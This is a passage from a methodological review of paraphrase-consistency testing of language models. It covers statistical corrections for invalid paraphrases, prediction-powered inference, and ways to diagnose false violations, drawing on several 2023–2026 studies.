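Both estimates from the audit are rough, particularly d, which is based on only 15 pairs. The table shows the corrected rate for a reported rate of 6.8% under different assumptions.

| Invalid share q | d = 30% | d = 60% | d = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.3% | 5.7% | 5.1% |
| 5% | 5.6% | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| 8% | 4.8% | 2.2% | −0.4% |

A rate cannot be negative. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that a negative estimate means no true rate could have produced the observed result with those error rates. They advise leaving out such combinations of error rates when trying a range of assumed values. When the error rates are estimated from an audit, a negative estimate can also occur by chance.

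If the errors in r, q and d are independent, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

Var(t) ≈ [Var(r) + (d − t)² Var(q) + q² Var(d)] / (1 − q)².

For the audit of 300 pairs, the standard error is 1.16 points, and the 95% interval for the true rate t runs from about 1.7% to 6.3%. The audit contributes about three quarters of the variance, so testing a million pairs instead of 2,000 would lower the standard error only to 1.0 points. A larger audit would be a better use of the money. For a model whose true rate is 1%, an audit with the same results would give an interval from below zero to about 3.2%, so it could not show that the model has any inconsistencies.

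A medical example from Edwards and colleagues has the same problem. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The correction lowered this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of the uncertainty came from the test's specificity, which was estimated from 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. For a paraphrase test, the denominator is 1 − q, which is usually close to 1. The numerator, r − qd, is the bigger problem, because for a strong model r and qd are both small and nearly equal. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity for one catalogue was estimated from too few labels, only three, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. The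 study kept the uncorrected rates as its main result.

*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's original interval performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use an adjusted version that adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count. In their simulations, this version contained the true value about 95% of the time, as intended.

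The usual formulas also treat all pairs as independent, although paraphrases of the same question tend to succeed or fail together. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in pairs of comments on scientific papers. It draws 82 papers at random with replacement, keeps all the pairs from each, draws new error rates to reflect the size of the audit, and applies the correction. It repeats this 10,000 times and uses the middle 95% of the results as the interval. A tester can use the same method but resample original questions instead of papers.

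When the measured rates of two models are each corrected, the uncertainty in both corrections affects the difference between them. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports a corrected difference between two experimental conditions with an interval that included zero, and concludes that this difference could not support a headline claim. In another of its comparisons, changing seven of 600 labels would have removed the difference.

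The correction can't add back violations that the test missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automatic judge that found no defects in a batch of conversations where people confirmed 23 defects. When the reported rate is zero, the formula gives zero or less, whatever the true rate is.

### A few human verdicts and many automatic ones

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a more general way to combine a small audit with a large automatic test. It takes the average automatic verdict over the whole test and corrects it by the average difference between human and automatic verdicts in the audit. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that poor automatic verdicts make the result less precise but don't bias it, if they were produced independently of the audited data. A tester who has used the audit to adjust the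 filter therefore needs to audit a new sample.

In the example with 2,000 pairs, the automatic verdict is that the answers differ, and the human verdict is that they differ and the paraphrase is valid. The answers differed on 20 of the 300 audited pairs, and the raters accepted 11 of those and rejected 9. The estimated share of all pairs that are real faults is

6.8% − 9/300 = 3.8%.

This is the numerator of the correction formula, r − qd. Dividing by the 95% of pairs that are valid gives 4.0% again.

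A tuned version, described in *PPI++* (2023), gives the automatic verdicts a weight λ:

estimate = audited rate of real faults + λ × (reported rate outside the audit − reported rate in the audit).

With λ = 0, the estimate uses only the audited pairs, and with λ = 1, it matches the original method's. The tuned version uses the λ that gives the smallest variance. The standard errors below come from applying the formulas in Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, to the example.

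| Method | Weight λ | Estimated share of real faults | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited pairs only | 0 | 3.7% | 1.10 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1 | 3.8% | 1.16 points |
| Tuned version | 0.47 | 3.7% | 0.81 points |

The original method does slightly worse here than ignoring the 1,700 unaudited pairs, because nearly half of the reported violations are false. The tuned version gives the reports about half the weight and is as precise as an audit of roughly 550 pairs alone.

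Lee and colleagues found a similar limit for the Rogan–Gladen correction. If the true rate is below about 6%, a judge with 95% sensitivity and specificity gives a less precise estimate than the human labels alone, even with unlimited automatic verdicts. Strong models may well have violation rates in that range.

Chen and colleagues proved that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction if the audit is a random sample of the test. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction because it remains unbiased when faults are more common in the audit than in the test, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. With either method, a tester needs a new audit after changing the generator or the filter, since the new paraphrases may contain different errors.

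When a test reports only 136 violations, the raters can read all of them, mixed with pairs that passed, instead of a random sample of 300 pairs. Only a reported violation can be false, so the raters can count the real faults directly, without estimating d. The tester still needs a random sample to estimate q, but a rough estimate is enough because dividing by 0.93 instead of 0.97 hardly changes the result.

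## Finding the cause of a reported violation

To count false violations, a tester has to decide what caused each reported one. Two answers can differ because the model's output varies from run to run, the program that compares the answers makes a mistake, the paraphrase changes the question, or the change in wording alone affects the model. The tester should rule out the first three causes before settling on the last. It makes sense to check the paraphrase after the other two, because a program can repeat a prompt and anyone can read two short answers, but judging a paraphrase takes more care.

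### One violation and its possible causes

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) gives an example of a violation in which GPT-4 had to decide whether a statement follows from a description ("entailment"), contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). The description says that a man is playing, and the statement says that he is performing. GPT-4 answered "neutral" to the original wording and "entailment" to a paraphrase. The findings in this table are invented to show what would support each verdict.

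| Check | Possible finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ask each wording ten times | Both wordings get "neutral" about seven times and "entailment" about three times | Randomness |
| Read both answers in full | The second answer is "This is not entailment", and the program looked only for the word "entailment" | Comparison error |
| Compare the two wordings | The paraphrase says that the man is playing for a crowd | Invalid paraphrase |
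| Give both wordings to other models | Most of them also change to "entailment" | Unclear, so read the paraphrase again |
| All of the above | The paraphrase is valid, GPT-4 changes its answer every time, and the other models don't | Fault in GPT-4 |

The ten repetitions matter because a single pair of answers is little help in distinguishing randomness from an effect of the paraphrase. If an inconsistent model answers "neutral" 70% of the time to either wording, one run of each will give different answers in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of cases, even though the paraphrase has no effect.

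Cho and colleagues blamed GPT-4. They considered "neutral" correct, because the man could be playing at home.

### A review of more than 900 violations

The example comes from a much larger study by Cho and colleagues, who searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 metamorphic relations for language tasks. They implemented 36 of them and used them to test GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, all from before 2025. The models answered questions about a text, judged entailment, scored sentiment, and named the relation between two people or things.

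Paraphrasing the text is one of the 36 relations. Others involve misspelling words, adding an irrelevant sentence, or inserting a negation that should change the answer. In 561,267 tests, the models violated the relations 18% of the time on average. The rate ranged from almost 0% to 80% depending on the relation, and was 17% for paraphrasing. GPT-4 had the lowest rate of the three models (14%) and Hermes 2 the highest (21%).

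The researchers then picked three violations at random for each combination of model, task and relation, and divided them among themselves. They judged 62% to be real faults. Faulty changes to the input were the most common cause of the rest.

| Cause of a false violation | Example |
|---|---|
| The program changed the input too much, or too little when the answer was supposed to change | "What is the capital of Chile?" became "What is the apitpul of Chile?" |
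| The comparison did not recognise two equivalent answers | One answer was "unknown", and the other said the same in different words |
| Both answers were correct | Charles II was the "son" of Charles I and also his "successor" |

Unrecognised "unknown" answers caused 31% of the false violations in question answering. In the relation task, 24% of the false violations occurred because more than one answer was correct. The program counted free-text answers as equivalent if their embedding similarity was above 0.8.

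The paper reports 937 reviewed violations in its introduction and 967 in its results. The second number fits the method better, since three violations for each combination would make at most 972. However, Terragni's later article and *LLMORPH* (2026), a short paper about the testing software, both report 937. The discrepancy hardly affects the result, because even if the 30 extra cases were all real faults or all false violations, the share of real faults among the 937 would be between 61% and 64%.

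The review covered all 36 relations, and the share of false violations varied from 0% to 70% by relation and task, so the 62% can't be taken as the rate for paraphrases. It also isn't an estimate for all the violations in the study, because the review gave a relation with only a few violations as much weight as one with thousands.

### False violations in earlier studies

Cho and colleagues also collected the rates of false violations from 15 earlier studies of language software. Most studies reported a range.

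| Task | Studies | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 8 | 0% | 57% |
| Question answering | 4 | 0% | 38% |
| Finding names in a text | 1 | 2% | 20% |
| Working out what pronouns refer to | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Several tasks | 1 | 2% | 8% |

They call their results comparable and conclude that testing language models doesn't produce substantially more false violations than testing older software. That reading is generous, because their average of 38% equals or exceeds the highest rate in 13 of the 15 studies. Some of the difference may come from their sampling, which gave unreliable relations the same weight as reliable ones.

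*Intergenerational Test Generation for Natural Language Processing Applications* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2023), in the last row of the table, describes a program that reduces a sentence to its core, such as "Downtown Jacksonville was ravaged by a fire", and puts optional phrases back one at a time, such as "On May 3". Between 92.7% and 97.5% of the violations it reported were real, depending on the task. The low error rate is plausible because the program, unlike a model that rewrites a whole sentence, has a record of exactly which phrase it added. This makes it easier to say how the addition should affect the answer.

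### Wrong answers that passed

Cho and colleagues had the correct answers for their original inputs, so they could count the wrong answers that the tests missed. In about 27% of tests, the relation held even though the model's answer to the original input was wrong. In another 10%, the answer was wrong and the test reported a violation. The tests therefore caught only about 10 in every 37 wrong answers.

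The 27% is probably too high, because some of these "wrong" answers were right. The data for the relation task list several valid relations for a pair, and the researchers picked one at random as the correct answer. In that task, 57% of the tests passed with an answer that counted as wrong. The share for the other three tasks is about 21%, calculated from the published figures.

In about 11% of tests, the original answer was correct but the test reported a violation. If the changed input was valid and the comparison was sound, the model made its mistake on the changed input, and checking only the original answer would have missed it.

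### What repetition can rule out

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues repeated identical wordings to estimate how much of their result was due to chance. The study by Cho and colleagues contains a similar control, because one of its 36 relations gives the model the same input twice. The answers failed to match in 10% of these tests, compared with 17% for paraphrasing. Randomness and errors in comparing the answers could therefore account for more than half of the paraphrase violations. This estimate is rough because the two relations did not have the same mix of tasks.

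Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 failed tests nine more times with the same inputs. Of these, 62% failed in at least six of the ten runs and 28% failed in all ten. They conclude that most violations are not random.

A violation that occurs every time isn't necessarily the model's fault. Among the violations the researchers reviewed, 21% of those caused by real faults appeared in all ten runs, compared with 46% of those caused by a faulty input. This makes sense because an invalid paraphrase stays invalid however often the tester uses it. Only 0% to 11% of comparison errors appeared every time, depending on the type.

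A tester might hope to remove false violations by keeping only those that occur in all ten runs. In this study, that would not have helped. Overall, 23% of the false violations were that stable, so the share of real faults among those remaining would have been

0.62 × 0.21 / (0.62 × 0.21 + 0.38 × 0.23) ≈ 60%,

slightly less than the original 62%. The filter would have removed most of the comparison errors but kept nearly half of the faulty inputs.

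### Answers that differ only in form

Comparison errors can also distort tests that score each answer against an answer key. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that such errors explain much of the sensitivity to wording that earlier studies reported. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each, and scored the answers in two ways.

The first scoring method was a fixed rule of the kind many benchmarks use. For multiple-choice questions, it compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the options. For open questions, a program compared the model's answer with the reference answer. On one benchmark, this gave "Fifty years" only half marks when the reference was "50 years". The second method was an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which saw the question, the reference answer and the model's answer.

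On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the accuracy of the model Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under the fixed rule, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was only 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points with the judge, but 12 values with so small a standard deviation can't be that far apart. It probably means 1.7.)

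Rankings became more stable too. The table shows the average rank correlation between templates.

| Benchmark | Fixed rule | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

MATH shows that a fixed rule can work well. Its program simplifies mathematical expressions and detects when two are equal, so it doesn't penalise a correct answer in an unusual form.

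A judge can also introduce variation. When Gemini judged its own answers on ARC-Challenge, their accuracy had a standard deviation of 2 points across the templates, compared with 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini judged them.

### Which claims about inconsistency survive

Hua and colleagues give good reason to doubt claims that a model's accuracy or rank depends heavily on the prompt, if the evidence comes from option probabilities or crude text matching. Their results cast much less doubt on claims about single questions. Three students graded one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, with 12 answers per question. For 73% of the questions, all 12 answers got the same grade. The researchers consider this high agreement, but the grade varied for the other 27%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it varied for 48%.

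The templates also kept the question's wording the same. They changed the instructions around it, the option labels and the requested answer format. The study therefore can't show how models respond when a tester rewords the question, as in a paraphrase test.

Rigid matching is also an unlikely explanation when the answers have a simple form. A program can compare two probabilities without interpreting any text, so this objection doesn't apply to the 2023 forecasting results. Faghih and colleagues converted mathematical answers to a common form before comparing them, so that 0.25 and 1/4 counted as the same, and still found answers that changed with the wording. For factual questions, they compared grades instead of answers. That can hide an inconsistency, because a model that names Sydney as Australia's capital under one wording and Melbourne under another is graded "incorrect" both times.

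### Reading the paraphrase again

If the answers really differ and repetition doesn't explain it, the tester should check the paraphrase against the equivalence standard, even if it passed an earlier check. The violation can show where to look. *LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked whether "I own a car" follows from "My car has four wheels". The model answers "yes". When a program changes the second sentence to "My vehicle has four wheels", the model answers "unknown", which is correct because a vehicle with four wheels may be a quad bike.

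Zhou and colleagues avoid such substitutions by writing each statement in formal logic, transforming it by a rule that guarantees equivalence, and translating the result into English. For example, "All birds can fly" becomes "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird". The translation can still introduce an error, so they checked a sample of the reported violations and found that few were false. The method works only for questions that a tester can express in formal logic.

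### Paraphrases that most models fail

Other models' answers can help a tester decide which paraphrases to reread. In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) took theorems from a library of machine-checked mathematics, had GPT-4o paraphrase them in several ways, and asked nine models whether each statement was true. They flag a paraphrase if at least six of the nine models answer the original correctly but fail the paraphrase. When only four models are tested, three such failures are enough.

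Thomas and Thomas flagged 11 paraphrases, describing five as confirmed errors and six as borderline. One original theorem is that a number that divides two others also divides their sum. In the paraphrase, the number divides the sum "exactly when it divides each". This is false, since 2 divides 1 + 1 but does not divide 1. The test counts a model's correct rejection of this paraphrase as an error.

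This paraphrase belongs to a group in which GPT-4o reworded logical connectives such as "if and only if". Two annotators checked 15 paraphrases from the group and found seven invalid, all of which the rule had flagged. Thomas and Thomas attribute about half of the group's failures to invalid paraphrases, because removing the seven lowered the failure rate from 22% to about 11%. These rates depend on very few items. The published totals imply that the main test, with 50 theorems, has only nine such paraphrases, so 22% would be two failures per model.

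Removing all 11 flagged paraphrases changed the models' overall results only slightly. Thomas and Thomas attribute about 84% of GPT-4o's remaining failures to the model itself, and a smaller share of DeepSeek's and Claude's.

### How GPT-4o fell from second to fourth

Thomas and Thomas then applied their rule to MathCheck, a published benchmark with 129 pairs of original and reworded problems. With four models, the rule flagged four pairs, or 3.1%. Removing those pairs moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth. The table shows how many pairs each model solved in both versions, calculated from the published percentages.

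| Model | All 129 pairs | After removing four |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 123 | 123 |
| GPT-4o | 122 | 119 |
| Claude Haiku | 121 | 121 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 120 | 120 |

GPT-4o gave the expected answer to three of the four flagged paraphrases, while the other models failed them. Thomas and Thomas conclude that these broken items inflated its score. But the models' original scores were only one pair apart, so a single different answer could have changed their ranking.

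The rule also disadvantages any model that succeeds where the other three fail, because it removes that model's success along with the others' failures, even when the paraphrase is valid. The new ranking is therefore more accurate only if the removed paraphrases were invalid, and the two that the paper describes are not clearly invalid.

In one reported violation, the original problem gives a time of 0.5 hours a day, and the paraphrase changes it to 30 minutes a day. All four models multiplied by 30 without converting the units. The two times are equal, so on this description the models made a real mistake. However, the paper calls this case "unit-stripping", so the paraphrase may also have left out a unit.

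The other paraphrase was wordy, and three models gave the distance of a throw instead of how far it went beyond a certain range. GPT-4o gave the expected answer, and it deserved the credit if the wording was clear enough for a careful reader. Restoring this pair would tie GPT-4o with DeepSeek V3 for third place.

### The objection that models share weaknesses

The rule assumes that models rarely make the same mistake on a valid question. Thomas and Thomas acknowledge that language models' errors are correlated, and they chose models from five companies to reduce the problem. Several models in their tests still made the same mistake on a valid question. They accepted the false statement that two sets A and B are equal whenever the overlap of A and B is A. The statement fails if A is a smaller set inside B.

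Suppose, for example, that 3% of paraphrases are invalid and the rule flags 90% of those. If the models' mistakes on valid paraphrases are rare and independent, almost all flagged paraphrases are invalid. But if 1% of the valid paraphrases mislead most models, about a quarter of the flagged paraphrases are valid. If 5% mislead most models, nearly two thirds are.

The rule is also less reliable on hard questions. When Thomas and Thomas used harder theorems, the models failed 28% to 35% of each kind of paraphrase. If nine models each fail 32% of valid paraphrases independently, at least six of them will fail the same paraphrase 3.5% of the time. At a failure rate of 5%, this would happen about once in a million paraphrases.

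Shared habits can also cause the opposite error. Thomas and Thomas read 40 of the MathCheck pairs and found four invalid paraphrases that the rule had missed. One changed "four times as old" to "four times more than", which strictly means five times. The models still gave the expected answer, presumably because they interpreted the phrase in its everyday sense.

In a controlled test, the rule flagged all eight paraphrases that Thomas and Thomas had deliberately made false and none of the correct ones. It missed another faulty paraphrase because the expected answer happened to be right for it. This shows that the rule works when most models can recognise the error.

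Failure across models is therefore a good reason to reread an item, but not enough to delete it. Asking the models for their reasons can help. One paraphrase claimed that the square of a number's absolute value equals the square of the number. Claude rejected it and gave the imaginary number i as a counterexample, since |i|² = 1 but i² = −1. The original theorem excludes such numbers, so the error was in the paraphrase. In the problem about 30 minutes a day, the models' calculations show the missing conversion.

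### When the model is at fault

Some violations pass every check. Claude Sonnet agreed that the square root of any real number is greater than or equal to zero, but denied that zero is less than or equal to the square root. People may disagree about the correct answer, because negative numbers have no real square root and the library uses a special convention for them. But rewriting a ≥ b as b ≤ a can't change whether it is true, so at least one of Claude's answers must be wrong.

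To measure how common such faults are, Thomas and Thomas removed the flagged paraphrases and counted how many of the theorems a model had judged correctly in the original wording it got wrong under at least one remaining paraphrase. Of the 43 theorems that every model had judged correctly, DeepSeek V3 got two wrong (4.7%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 got 18 wrong (41.9%).

Most of the models also answered each question eight times, with some randomness. Claude Haiku changed its answer on 37.5% of the theorems it knew. On 35.4%, it got at least one rewording wrong in at least three quarters of the runs, so chance explains few of its failures.

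Some of the remaining paraphrases may be invalid, because the rule removes only those that most models fail. If an error in a paraphrase changes the answers of only one or two accurate models, the paraphrase stays in the test and counts against them. This probably doesn't explain Haiku's high rate, since the less accurate models generally changed their answers more often.

As a further control, Thomas and Thomas changed each theorem slightly to make it false and then had Claude paraphrase the result. Haiku wrongly accepted a paraphrase for 14.6% of the false statements it had first rejected, but wrongly rejected one for 39.6% of the true theorems it knew. Thomas and Thomas conclude that paraphrasing makes models reject true statements more often than it makes them accept false ones. This control is harder to interpret, because invalid paraphrases would produce the same pattern. A careless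 change can easily make a true theorem false but will seldom make a false one true.

Confirming a fault doesn't show the developer what to repair. As Terragni points out, a failed test of ordinary software usually leads to a particular place in the code, whereas the cause of a language model's error may lie in billions of parameters. The developer can change the prompt, filter the answers or train the model further, and then has to rerun the test to see whether the change helped.
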